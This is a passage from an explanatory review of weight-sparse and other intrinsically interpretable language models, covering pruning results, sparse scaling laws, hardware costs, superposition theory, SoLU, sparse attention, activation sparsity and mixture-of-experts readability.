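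Later models lost more from pruning. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which scores each weight by its size and the inputs it receives. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion, raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26, adding about 0.25 to the loss. Removing the smallest weights instead raised perplexity to 17.29. Larger models did not clearly do better. In the LLaMA-2 family, Wanda raised perplexity by 25% in the model with 7 billion weights, 22% in the one with 13 billion and 28% in the one with 70 billion.

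SparseGPT does about as well as Wanda at 50% sparsity, so the older models probably lost less because they had more unused capacity. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) raised this possibility in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, where they questioned whether one-step pruning would work as well on smaller models trained on much more data for their size.

The pattern of zeros also matters. Some Nvidia chips can speed up a model if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Pruning LLaMA-7B to this pattern with Wanda raised its perplexity to 11.53, compared with 7.26 when Wanda removed the same share of weights without the pattern.

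### What a nonzero weight is worth

These experiments compare a pruned network with the larger network it came from. A developer who wants a small model could instead train a small dense one. Zhu and Gupta (2017) pointed out in *To prune, or not to prune* that this might work just as well if the original networks were far too large for their tasks.

Frantar and colleagues made the comparison with transformers trained on very large collections of text and images, where extra capacity keeps paying off. They trained 48 language models and 112 image models, deleting weights gradually between 25% and 75% of the way through training. The loss followed this formula:

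loss = (*a*(1 − *S*)^*b* + *c*) × (1/*N*)^*p* + (*d*/*D*)^*q* + *e*

*S* is the share of weights that are zero, *N* is the number of nonzero weights and *D* is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Sparsity has an effect only through the first bracket, which shrinks as *S* rises but never falls below *c*, so adding more zeros brings diminishing returns. Because this bracket multiplies the term for model size, sparsity changes that term by the same proportion in small and large models.

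In the language models, each nonzero weight was equivalent to 1.59 weights in a dense model at 50% sparsity, 2.16 at 75%, and 2.63 at 87.5%. If a model has 80 million weights, of which 10 million are nonzero, the formula predicts that it will perform like a dense model with about 26 million weights, given the same data. That is much better than a dense model with 10 million weights, but much worse than one with 80 million.

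The sparse model in this example also starts training with all 80 million weights, which takes extra computation that a small dense model could use to train for longer. Frantar and colleagues therefore asked when sparsity gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation and a fixed number of nonzero weights. They measured training length relative to the "Chinchilla" amount, the length that makes the best use of computation for a dense model. In their language models, 50% sparsity was best at just under three times that length if chips could skip every zero, and at about 70 times if chips gained nothing from the zeros during training.

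Jin and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler rule. They take the usual formula for predicting a dense model's loss and replace the number of weights with the average number active during training. For example, a model with 100 million weights for the first half of training and 20 million for the second averages 60 million. It should reach the same final loss as a dense model with 60 million weights, even though it ends with only 20 million. They tested four pairs of sparse and dense models with matching averages, and the two models in each pair reached similar losses. They found the same result with models of more than a billion weights.

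According to Jin and colleagues, a developer can train a sparse model to the same quality as a dense one with the same training computation, and end up with a smaller model. However, they count only the computation that the nonzero weights would need, and their own program still performed the multiplications by zero.

### Compression and interpretability need different amounts of sparsity

Jin and colleagues tested sparsities from 20% to 80%, and their rule, which predicts a model's loss from its average number of weights over training, cannot hold at every sparsity. Suppose pruning removes weights at a steady rate until almost none are left halfway through training. The average over the whole run is still a quarter of the starting number, so the rule would predict the same loss as a dense model a quarter of the original size. A network with almost no connections could not achieve that loss.

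Frantar and colleagues' formula levels off, which is more plausible, but their main experiments stop at 87.5% sparsity. When they kept one weight in 64, the model sometimes did slightly worse than a less sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights. They suspect that flaws in the pruning and training process caused this.

The table applies their language-model results to the example transformer from the first section. "Routes" are the ways to trace one neuron back to the neurons of an earlier MLP layer.

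| Weights at zero | Dense weights that one nonzero weight is worth | Inputs per neuron | Routes back from one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2,048 | 16.8 million |
| 50% | 1.59 | 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| 75% | 2.16 | 512 | 1.0 million |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 256 | 262,000 |
| 99% | outside the main experiments | 20 | 1,700 |
| 99.9% | outside the main experiments | 2 | 17 |

Compression usually removes between half and nine tenths of the weights, which saves a lot of memory but leaves far too many connections for a person to trace. Interpretability research removes 99% or more, a range the scaling laws do not cover. The lottery tickets that kept 1.5% to 4% of their weights come closer to that range, but they came from networks with more capacity than their easy tasks needed. On ImageNet, a harder task, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues report that pruning 98% of ResNet-50's weights reduced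 its accuracy to 69%. The moderate loss of capability from ordinary compression is therefore weak evidence that the loss from extreme sparsity will be acceptable.

### Does pruning make a network easier to understand?

Pruning might make individual neurons easier to interpret even if too many connections remain. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) explains the reasoning: a compressed network may discard redundant information and keep the features that best distinguish one thing from another.

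In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau examined pruned versions of ResNet-50 using network dissection, which identifies neurons that respond to a concept people can name. They removed 20% of the remaining weights at a time, and accuracy held up as long as at least 16.8% of the original weights were left. They deleted connections but no neurons, so a pruned network could still have as many readable neurons as the original. But network dissection assesses neurons one at a time and does not test whether the connections between them have become easier to follow.

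von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet, which is another name for the InceptionV1 network in which Olah and colleagues traced the dog-head detector. They found no significant relationship between the share of weights removed and an automatic interpretability score. Networks with extremely low accuracy could also score highly, so von Rad and Seuffert doubt that the score reflects whether people can understand why a network makes correct decisions. *SPADE* (2023) is more optimistic and describes its results as demonstrating a positive effect of pruning on interpretability.

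The OpenAI team found that pruning a dense model for one task left a much larger circuit than pruning a sparse model did, so pruning a dense model was no substitute for sparse training. But the team removed only whole nodes, and removing single weights as well might have narrowed the gap.

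## How much capability do weight-sparse models lose, and does the loss shrink with scale?

Gao and colleagues studied more extreme sparsity than most of the pruning experiments did. They trained models with different widths and levels of sparsity, then plotted each model's pretraining loss against the average size of its circuits. Lower values are better for both.

Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but higher loss. A model is on its training method's capability-interpretability frontier if no other model trained with that method has both lower loss and smaller circuits. Changing the number of nonzero weights (L0) moves a model along this frontier, so a developer who wants smaller circuits has to accept higher loss.

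Widening the models improved the tradeoff between capability and interpretability. Adding channels while keeping the number of layers and the number of nonzero weights (L0) fixed reduced both the loss and the size of the circuits.

### Why extra width helps

A wider model can do anything a narrower one with the same L0 can do, because it can include all the narrower model's connections and leave its other neurons unused. The wider model also has fewer connections per neuron.

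A nonzero weight carries information in its position as well as its value. Picking one position out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, so recording the positions of L0 nonzero weights takes at most L0 × log₂ *N* bits. The exact number is lower because the order of the weights doesn't matter. For 1 million nonzero weights, the pattern takes about 4.7 million bits in a model with 10 million weights, 8.1 million bits in one with 100 million, and 11.4 million bits in one with 1 billion. A wider model can therefore store more of what it has learned in the pattern of its connections, without giving people more connections to trace.

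The returns diminish, however, because each tenfold increase in total size adds only about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight. It also requires ten times as much computation if the program multiplies by the zeros too. The formula doesn't predict how far the loss will fall.

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in small networks that are not transformers. One network had eight hidden neurons and had to detect whether all four inputs were on in any of eight groups. The researchers split each neuron in two, divided its inputs between the halves, and deleted the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same. After further training, the original network reached 78.7% accuracy, while the split network reached 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random and 99.4% when they kept each group together.

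Kong and colleagues attribute the gains from splitting to reduced interference. Two groups can interfere at a neuron only if that neuron receives all eight of their inputs. If each neuron receives a random half of the inputs, the chance of this is about 1 in 256 (½⁸). There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128 of what it was. The gains were largest when the network had few neurons for the number of features it needed. Kong and colleagues also saw improvements in image classifiers but did not test transformers. In *Sparse Transformer*, moderate extra width likewise offset the loss from extreme activation sparsity.

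### How far the models have scaled

More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so, unlike more width, it did not improve the frontier at the amounts of data Gao and colleagues used.

The trade-off also depends on how researchers measure interpretability. In a separate test, the team forced every node in a circuit to take only two values and measured how much worse the circuit did its task. Such a node is easier to explain because a reader doesn't have to account for how strongly it is active. The results were noisy, but wider models with the same number of nonzero weights (L0) generally did better, as they did for circuit size. Models with fewer nonzero weights generally did worse, possibly because they compensate for having fewer connections by encoding more information in the strength of each activation.

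Gao and colleagues report that it is still hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They want to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights.

Published work does not appear to have passed that limit by late 2026. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reported on sparse models with only tens of thousands of nonzero weights. In November, Barez and colleagues still described scaling as a challenge.

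Whether the capability gap shrinks with scale depends on how one measures it. Frantar and colleagues' formula, fitted to moderately sparse models, predicts that the difference in loss between sparse and dense models of the same total size narrows as both grow. But it also predicts that, at a given sparsity, a sparse model matches a dense model that is a fixed fraction of its size. If that held at 99% sparsity, the difference in loss would shrink with scale, but closing it would still take the same proportion of extra computation. Gao and colleagues give a range for the extra computation but don't report a trend with model size.

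### What multiplying by zero costs

Multiplications by zero could account for much of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation that Gao and colleagues estimate, though they do not break the estimate down by cause. Their training program multiplies by the zeros as if the model were dense. If 1% of the weights are nonzero, it does 100 multiplications for every useful one, and if 0.1% are nonzero, it does 1,000. If each nonzero weight were about as useful as a weight in a dense model, the multiplications by zero would account for the whole range.

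A program that skips the zeros can't use the fastest part of the chip. Nvidia's H100, widely used for AI, gets most of its speed from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers. They can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. The rest of the chip can handle weights one at a time, but performs only about 60 trillion per second.

Tensor cores could skip an all-zero block, but when the nonzero weights are scattered, hardly any blocks are all zero. A block of 128 × 256 weights has 32,768 entries, so even if only 0.1% of the weights are nonzero, it contains about 33 nonzero ones on average.

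The slower circuits run at about one-sixteenth of the tensor cores' speed, so skipping the zeros saves time only if fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero (60/989 ≈ 0.061). That assumes they reach their full speed. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the slower circuits beat the tensor cores only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

A break-even point of 1% means that each useful multiplication takes about 100 times as long as in a dense model. If the program multiplies by every zero, a sparse model with 0.1% of its weights nonzero takes 1,000 times as long to run as a small dense model with the same number of nonzero weights. Skipping the zeros would reduce this to about 100 times, or to 16 times if the slower circuits reached full speed.

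Some Nvidia chips run faster when two of every four weights are zero, but this helps little here because it can at most double the speed. A matrix with 1% of its weights nonzero almost always fits this pattern, but the chip still processes half of the positions, nearly all of them zeros. Gao and colleagues generally measured speedups of less than twofold.

They also argue that a chip designed for sparse models could not fully match a dense chip. It would have to send each scattered weight separately from memory to the right arithmetic circuit, and the wiring for all the possible routes would take up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

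Kong and colleagues note, however, that loading the nonzero weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so adding neurons without adding nonzero weights could suit modern chips. A sparse model must also store each nonzero weight's position, which takes at least 8 bits if 1% of the weights are nonzero. With 8-bit positions and 16-bit weights, the sparse matrix would need 1.5% of the memory of a dense matrix of the same dimensions, and 1.5 times the memory of a small dense matrix with as many nonzero weights.

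### Extra costs during training

A program that skipped the zeros efficiently would make training at most three times as fast. For each layer, a training step involves three large multiplications, which take about the same amount of work in a dense layer. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to the layer's inputs, and the third computes the gradient for the weights. The first two multiply by the weights, so a program could skip the zeros there. The third multiplies activations by errors, so it would take just as long even if skipping zeros reduced the time for the other two to nothing.

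Most of the resulting gradient is wasted, because the program keeps only the L0 largest weights after each step. But it has to compute the changes before it can identify those weights. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which weights will be largest, or checking less often, as RigL does.

AdamW also needs as much memory for a sparse model as for a dense one, because it keeps two running averages for every weight, even those that are currently zero. These averages, called Adam moments, track the gradient and its square. When the team kept them only for the most important weights, training was always noticeably worse. They suggest trying methods that need less memory.

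Starting with a dense model and gradually making it sparse also takes a lot of compute. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100% to 1% over the first half of training, it averages about 26% over the whole run. Even a program that skipped every zero with no overhead would do about 26 times as much work as if the model had been 1% nonzero from the start. Gao and colleagues found that the gradual reduction helped substantially, but they also reached a similar final loss when they removed most of the weights within the first few steps.

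Some of the computation also goes to dead neurons, which contribute nothing to the model's predictions. The team thinks better ways of restarting these neurons would help, and that their method could search more efficiently for the best pattern of connections. They tried several changes to speed up training, but many would have required redesigning their code in ways that slowed research. The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times therefore describes research code, and better training methods could lower it.

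Gao and colleagues call it "impossible" for weight-sparse models of this kind to catch up with dense ones in kernel efficiency. A kernel is a program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. Its efficiency here means how quickly the chip can do useful multiplications when the weights are scattered, which affects both training and running a model. Gao and colleagues believe that the problems with gradients, Adam moments and gradual pruning are all tractable, but these problems create unnecessary work during training, so solving them would not make the finished model more efficient to run.

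A sparse model could still make up for slow kernels if it needed far fewer useful multiplications than a dense one. If the slower circuits ran at full speed, each nonzero weight would have to match about 16 dense weights. The highest ratio in Frantar and colleagues' main experiments was 2.63 dense weights per nonzero weight, at 87.5% sparsity.

### What a network could lose without superposition

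Even with ideal chips and training methods, sparse models might be at a disadvantage if dense models benefit from overlapping concepts, which is called superposition. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility because some nodes in their circuits still have several functions. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that it might disappear in much wider models, with millions of channels instead of thousands.

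A network can store many overlapping concepts in a few channels, but it must also compute new concepts from them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied how many neurons this takes. Suppose a network has 1,000 yes-or-no features and must work out whether both features in each pair are present. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, which requires 499,500 neurons.

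In their more efficient design, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. A later layer computes whether French and chess are both present by averaging all the neurons that connect to both. These neurons are all active if both features are present. If only French is present, a neuron among them becomes active only if it also connects to another feature that is present. This is rare because few features are present at once, and averaging keeps the resulting error small.

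Hänni and colleagues proved that the number of neurons this design needs grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of features, even if the inputs themselves overlap. They also extended the idea to networks with many layers. According to their result, a network with *d* neurons per layer can imitate a logical circuit with about *d*^1.5 parts per layer. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could imitate a circuit with about 1 million parts per layer.

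These results assume that each feature is either present or absent, that only a few are present at once, and that the network is very large. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the slower-growing factors can be enormous. One bound contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features. Using one neuron for each pair of features would take about 500 billion neurons, so the saving at realistic sizes could be much smaller than the formulas suggest. Shi and colleagues also describe the argument for many-layered networks as a proof sketch.

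### Superposition saves neurons more than weights

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that this kind of saving has limits. Suppose a single network design must check any list of 1 million pairs, in any order, with only its weights changing between lists. One set of pairs alone has 1,000,000! possible orders, and each needs different weights. Distinguishing all these orders takes about 18.5 million bits (log₂ of 1,000,000!).

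If each weight stores 8 bits, the network needs at least 2.3 million weights, however it overlaps its features. That is a square matrix of about 1,500 × 1,500. In general, computing *m* features of this kind takes at least about *m* log *m* bits of weights, and therefore at least about √(*m* log *m*) neurons. A similar limit applies even if the network is allowed some errors. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit.

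A sparse network can come close to the minimum number of bits without any superposition. Suppose there are 1,500 input features, and a million pairs of them each have their own neuron with two nonzero weights. Specifying which pair a neuron detects takes about 20 bits, so the whole network takes about 20 million, against a minimum of 18.5 million. But it needs a million neurons, whereas a network with superposition might need only a few thousand. If a chip multiplies by every zero, the weight matrix takes 1.5 billion multiplications, of which only 2 million are useful.

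In this idealised task, a model without superposition needs many more neurons but few extra nonzero weights. The extra neurons take a lot of compute mainly because chips process scattered weights inefficiently. The representational and hardware overheads may therefore overlap, and adding them together would count the overlap twice.

Adler and Shavit say their result limits how far developers can sparsify a model without reducing what it can compute. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because the proof covers a design that must handle every task in a large family. A network built for one task can be smaller. To apply the limit to a real language model, researchers would have to show that the model's tasks resemble those in the proof.

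### Do trained networks benefit from superposition?

Training may also find different solutions from the ones in the proofs. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), small networks trained to check all pairs learned dense solutions, in which each answer combines the outputs of many neurons. Freezing the first layer at random values gave a similar pattern, and the learned weights did better than random ones by only a constant factor.

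Shi and colleagues describe another case in which an apparent benefit disappeared. Researchers trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50, which suggested that each neuron was handling more than one input. Later work traced the advantage to the task setup, which mixed the inputs together slightly. Without the mixing, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. It shared its neurons among all 100 only when researchers changed the training objective to penalise large errors more heavily.

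Evidence also suggests that superposition affects how much models gain from size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks much like those of Elhage and colleagues, but added a setting that controlled how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, a network represented only the most common features, and its loss came from leaving out the rest. With strong overlap, it represented all the features, and its loss came from interference between them. This interference shrank as networks got wider, and doubling the number of channels roughly halved the loss.

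Widening a network reduces its loss much less when features don't overlap. Suppose the second most common feature appears 1/2^1.2 times as often as the most common one, the third 1/3^1.2 times as often, and so on. In a very large set of such features, the loss without overlap falls roughly as 1/width^0.2. Doubling the width lowers the loss by 13%, and halving the loss requires a network 32 times as wide. If sparse training prevented language models from overlapping features, the capability lost to sparsity could grow with scale.

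Liu, Liu and Gore found strong overlap between features in four families of open language models, and loss fell almost in inverse proportion to width. But as Shi and colleagues note, this analysis treated each token as a feature and looked for overlap only in the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions. It did not measure the earlier layers, where most of the computation happens. The toy experiments also compare networks of the same width, while a sparse model can have many more neurons than a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights.

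Overlap can also harm a dense model. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread measured this in a trained one-layer transformer, where some of the effective connections between tokens made predictions worse. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every connection size, so size did not distinguish them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata disputes that superposition explains the best-known polysemantic neurons. If dense models rely on superposition less than researchers have assumed, sparse models have less to lose by avoiding it. Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition lets a network use fewer weights or less computation to produce an answer.

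## Can other kinds of sparsity give readable models at lower cost?

Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, so researchers have looked for ways to build readable models that need less compute. Most of these methods keep the weights dense and instead limit features such as the number of active neurons or the number of earlier tokens each token can draw on. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys designs of this kind alongside weight sparsity.

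### Softmax linear units: a warning about cheap gains

An early attempt came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that turns a neuron's sum into its activation. The usual functions treat each neuron separately. The new one, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

The activation function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share, which is proportional to *e* raised to that input. The shares add up to 1. Four neurons with inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 therefore have outputs of about 2, 0, 2 and 0. A single input of 4 next to three zeros stays close to 4, but four inputs of 1 each shrink to 0.25. So a concept keeps its strength if the model represents it with one neuron, but loses it if the model spreads it over many.

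On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team then added a LayerNorm, a standard step that subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the standard deviation. With this step, SoLU models of up to 50 billion weights performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

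To measure readability, team members looked at passages where a neuron was most active, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called it interpretable if, after a minute or two, they found one idea that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 50-billion-weight model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The team examined 60 neurons per model, so this difference is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance.

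The added LayerNorm also seems to have let unreadable features back in. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and some concept gives 50 of them an input of 1 and the rest an input of 0. SoLU reduces the 50 to about 0.015 each, so a researcher would see almost nothing in the activations. LayerNorm then rescales the 50 neurons to 1 and the others to −1. If one of the other neurons has an input of 10, the concept almost disappears, even after LayerNorm. Concepts spread across many neurons can therefore still affect the output, but mainly when no single neuron is strongly active.

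Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that, after LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and unblinded. The team also became more pessimistic about its readability measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

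SoLU shows that a method can improve a readability score with almost no loss of capability while part of the computation moves to where the researchers are not measuring. The team still considered it an improvement because it let them understand many neurons they could not understand before, especially in the first MLP layer.

### Removing links between tokens

In ordinary attention, each token receives at least a tiny amount of information from every earlier token. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of these links between tokens from already trained models. They call each link an attention edge. It joins two tokens in a particular text, whereas an edge in OpenAI's circuits is a weight.

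Their method adds a gate for each pair of tokens in each attention head. The query and key determine the probability that the gate opens, and nothing passes through a closed gate. The rest of the attention calculation is unchanged, so the model can start from its existing weights. Training then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the loss at or below a target, τ. It does this by minimising

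expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − τ)

The number λ adjusts automatically. It rises when the loss is above the target, which shifts training toward better predictions, and falls when the loss is below the target, which shifts training toward closing more gates. The researchers therefore choose how much capability they are willing to lose, and the method determines how much sparsity that allows.

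| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention links kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues say this keeps the original loss, but they set the loss targets slightly above it. OLMo's loss increase of 0.047 raises its perplexity by about 5%. The sparse OLMo scored about as well as the original on a set of standard benchmarks. In a text of 512 tokens, 0.44% of the possible links is only one or two per token in each head.

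The circuits became smaller too. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links. The team found these circuits by activation patching, which can miss parts of a circuit that both prompts in a pair use. This limitation applies to both the sparse and original models, so the comparison may hold even if the circuits are incomplete.

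This method does not make MLP neurons readable. To study them in GPT-2, Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate model that imitates the MLP layers using a much larger set of sparse features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they traced how the features for "large" influenced the answer "small". Five attention heads carried 80% of this influence in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Training a transcoder for OLMo, the larger model, would have taken too much compute, so the OLMo results cover only attention. They also say the method needs more testing on tasks that require dense or long-range attention.

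### Keeping only a few neurons active

*Sparse Transformer* tests activation sparsity in small models trained on simple children's stories. Its main model has 8,192 neurons per MLP layer and keeps only the eight largest activations for each token. The rest become exactly zero, so a later step cannot scale them back up the way LayerNorm could with SoLU.

To score readability, a language model wrote a description of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, based on the text where the neuron was most active. It then used the description to guess whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing at random would give 50%. Width alone therefore explains little of the improvement. The test picked active examples in proportion to how strongly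 the neuron fired, so, as with SoLU, the results are less informative about weak activations.

The sparse model has eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model with the same loss. To measure this trade-off, the researchers trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015

*M* is the number of MLP neurons per channel and *K* is the number that stay active. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3% (8^0.015 ≈ 1.03), and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. The extra width takes more computation because the program must calculate every neuron's activation to find the eight largest. Very wide layers also waste neurons. With a layer twice as wide as the main model's and eight active neurons, 22.9% of the neurons were dead. All 35 models have five layers and 256 channels,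 so the formula is weak evidence about large models.

Individual predictions needed few neurons. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability, and deleting those 11 from the full model reduced the probability to a fifth of its original value. In 14 of 15 other prompts, the search for a circuit reached 95% with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median was 12.

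The nodes in these circuits are MLP neurons, and each edge represents one neuron's influence on another, which may pass through many weights. Each circuit explains one prediction, whereas OpenAI's circuits each cover a whole task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small neuron circuits in ordinary dense models too.

The researchers also used the model to study superposition by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has eight times as many. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined four unrelated roles, including predicting body parts and expressions of time. This fits the conjecture that dense networks are compressed versions of larger sparse ones. But the researchers built this dense layer by compressing a sparse one, so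 the result does not show that ordinary training does the same.

### Activation sparsity can make models faster

Activation sparsity can even save computation in larger models. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA trained models with 0.5 to 2 billion weights using ReLU and a penalty on average activation size. They wanted to make the models faster, not more readable.

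Their 1.5-billion-weight model has 5,632 neurons in each MLP layer. Without the penalty, an average of 911 were active at a time. With the recommended penalty, fewer than 30 were active, the loss rose by less than 2%, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. The 2-billion-weight sparse model processed text 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster than its dense counterpart.

Chips handle sparse activations better than scattered zero weights because the program can skip a whole row or column of a matrix when a neuron is inactive, and the weights it still needs are next to one another in memory.

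Cetin and colleagues did not test whether the neurons became more readable. The result from *Sparse Transformer* suggests they might have, but the two methods differ. A fixed limit of eight forces every token to use few neurons, while the penalty allows some tokens to activate several hundred.

### Are mixture-of-experts models easier to read?

Mixture-of-experts models are already common, so developers who use them would give up nothing extra for any gain in readability. How their capability compares with that of dense models depends on whether one counts all their weights or only those each token uses. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 21.1 million weights, of which each token uses 14.8 million. Its loss was 1.579, much better than the 1.655 of a dense model with about as many weights as each token used, but slightly worse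 than the 1.561 of a dense model with the same total.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found less superposition in toy expert networks than in dense ones with the same number of either active or total weights. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. If a classifier works nearly as well with one neuron as with 64, the model represents the concept largely on that neuron.

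Single neurons did much better in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral, which uses a quarter. OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights but uses only a billion per token, beat a dense OLMo model of the same total size, so total size does not explain the advantage over dense models.

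The method may make the expert models look better than they are. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues picked the best expert in the whole model and tested it only on tokens that the model had sent there. A model with 64 experts per layer gets 64 chances where a dense model gets one, and its router has already partly sorted the tokens. The test also looks for a neuron that detects a given concept, so it could miss a second meaning if few of the test examples contained it.

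Herbst and colleagues also propose explaining whole experts, which would leave far fewer parts to describe. They automatically labelled hundreds of experts and concluded that each specialises in a narrow task, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

However, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that the neurons for one subject were spread over several experts, and that those experts also processed text on other subjects. In each layer of six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to the output for a given kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds.

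However, the experts were not arbitrary groups, because 13–23% of them held 66–83% of the neurons that were in the top set for only one kind of text. A label for an expert can therefore be roughly right and still leave out much of what the expert does. Zhou and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributes, but not what it means.

### Experts with one neuron each

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) reduced each expert to a single neuron. For every token, a gating network picks eight neurons from a very large pool, and several such pools work in parallel. The network scores two short lists and combines them to avoid scoring every neuron. For example, two lists of 1,000 entries can identify any of a million neurons. In the largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the weights in these layers.

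The neurons have no ReLU or similar function. Once the gating network has made its choice, the layer just adds up eight simple products, which makes it easier to analyse mathematically. Removing ReLU also improved performance, lowering perplexity from 21.1 to 18.2 in a model with 1.2 billion weights.

Schug compared this design with dense layers and two kinds of mixture-of-experts layers, using models of up to 4 billion weights. The design improved perplexity with the same number of arithmetic operations, but it may not train faster on current chips.

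The evidence on readability comes from a much smaller model, which has four layers and was trained on children's stories. Schug took the set of neurons selected for each token and searched for other tokens with similar sets. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, and a character's name matched other names, but the closest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection to it.

The choice of neurons also affected what the model predicted. In sentences such as "The turtle was slow", replacing one noun's fingerprint with another's moderately shifted the prediction towards the second noun's adjective. Schug did not score the neurons against those of a dense model, so it is unclear how much more readable they are.

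### Readable models with billions of weights

Guide Labs has built language models with 8 billion weights, designed to be readable. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) forced every prediction through a concept module, which expresses the model's internal state in concepts that people can understand. The company released a model of this kind in February 2026. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

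These figures do not isolate the concept module's effect on capability, which would require a comparison with a model trained on the same text without one. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as the company increased training compute by three orders of magnitude. Both could improve even if the readable models remained less capable than ordinary ones.

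A GreaterWrong forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes the concept module as essentially a sparse autoencoder just before the output. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The post argues that training these entries to match labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts do not drive its decisions. If the module comes only at the end, it can show which concepts the model arrived at but not how the earlier layers produced them.

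*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and Henry, 2026) addresses this second problem by putting a sparse bottleneck in every layer, so that later layers can use only the features that pass through it. The paper describes the penalty as "a manageable interpretability tax", but its model is only about the size of GPT-2.
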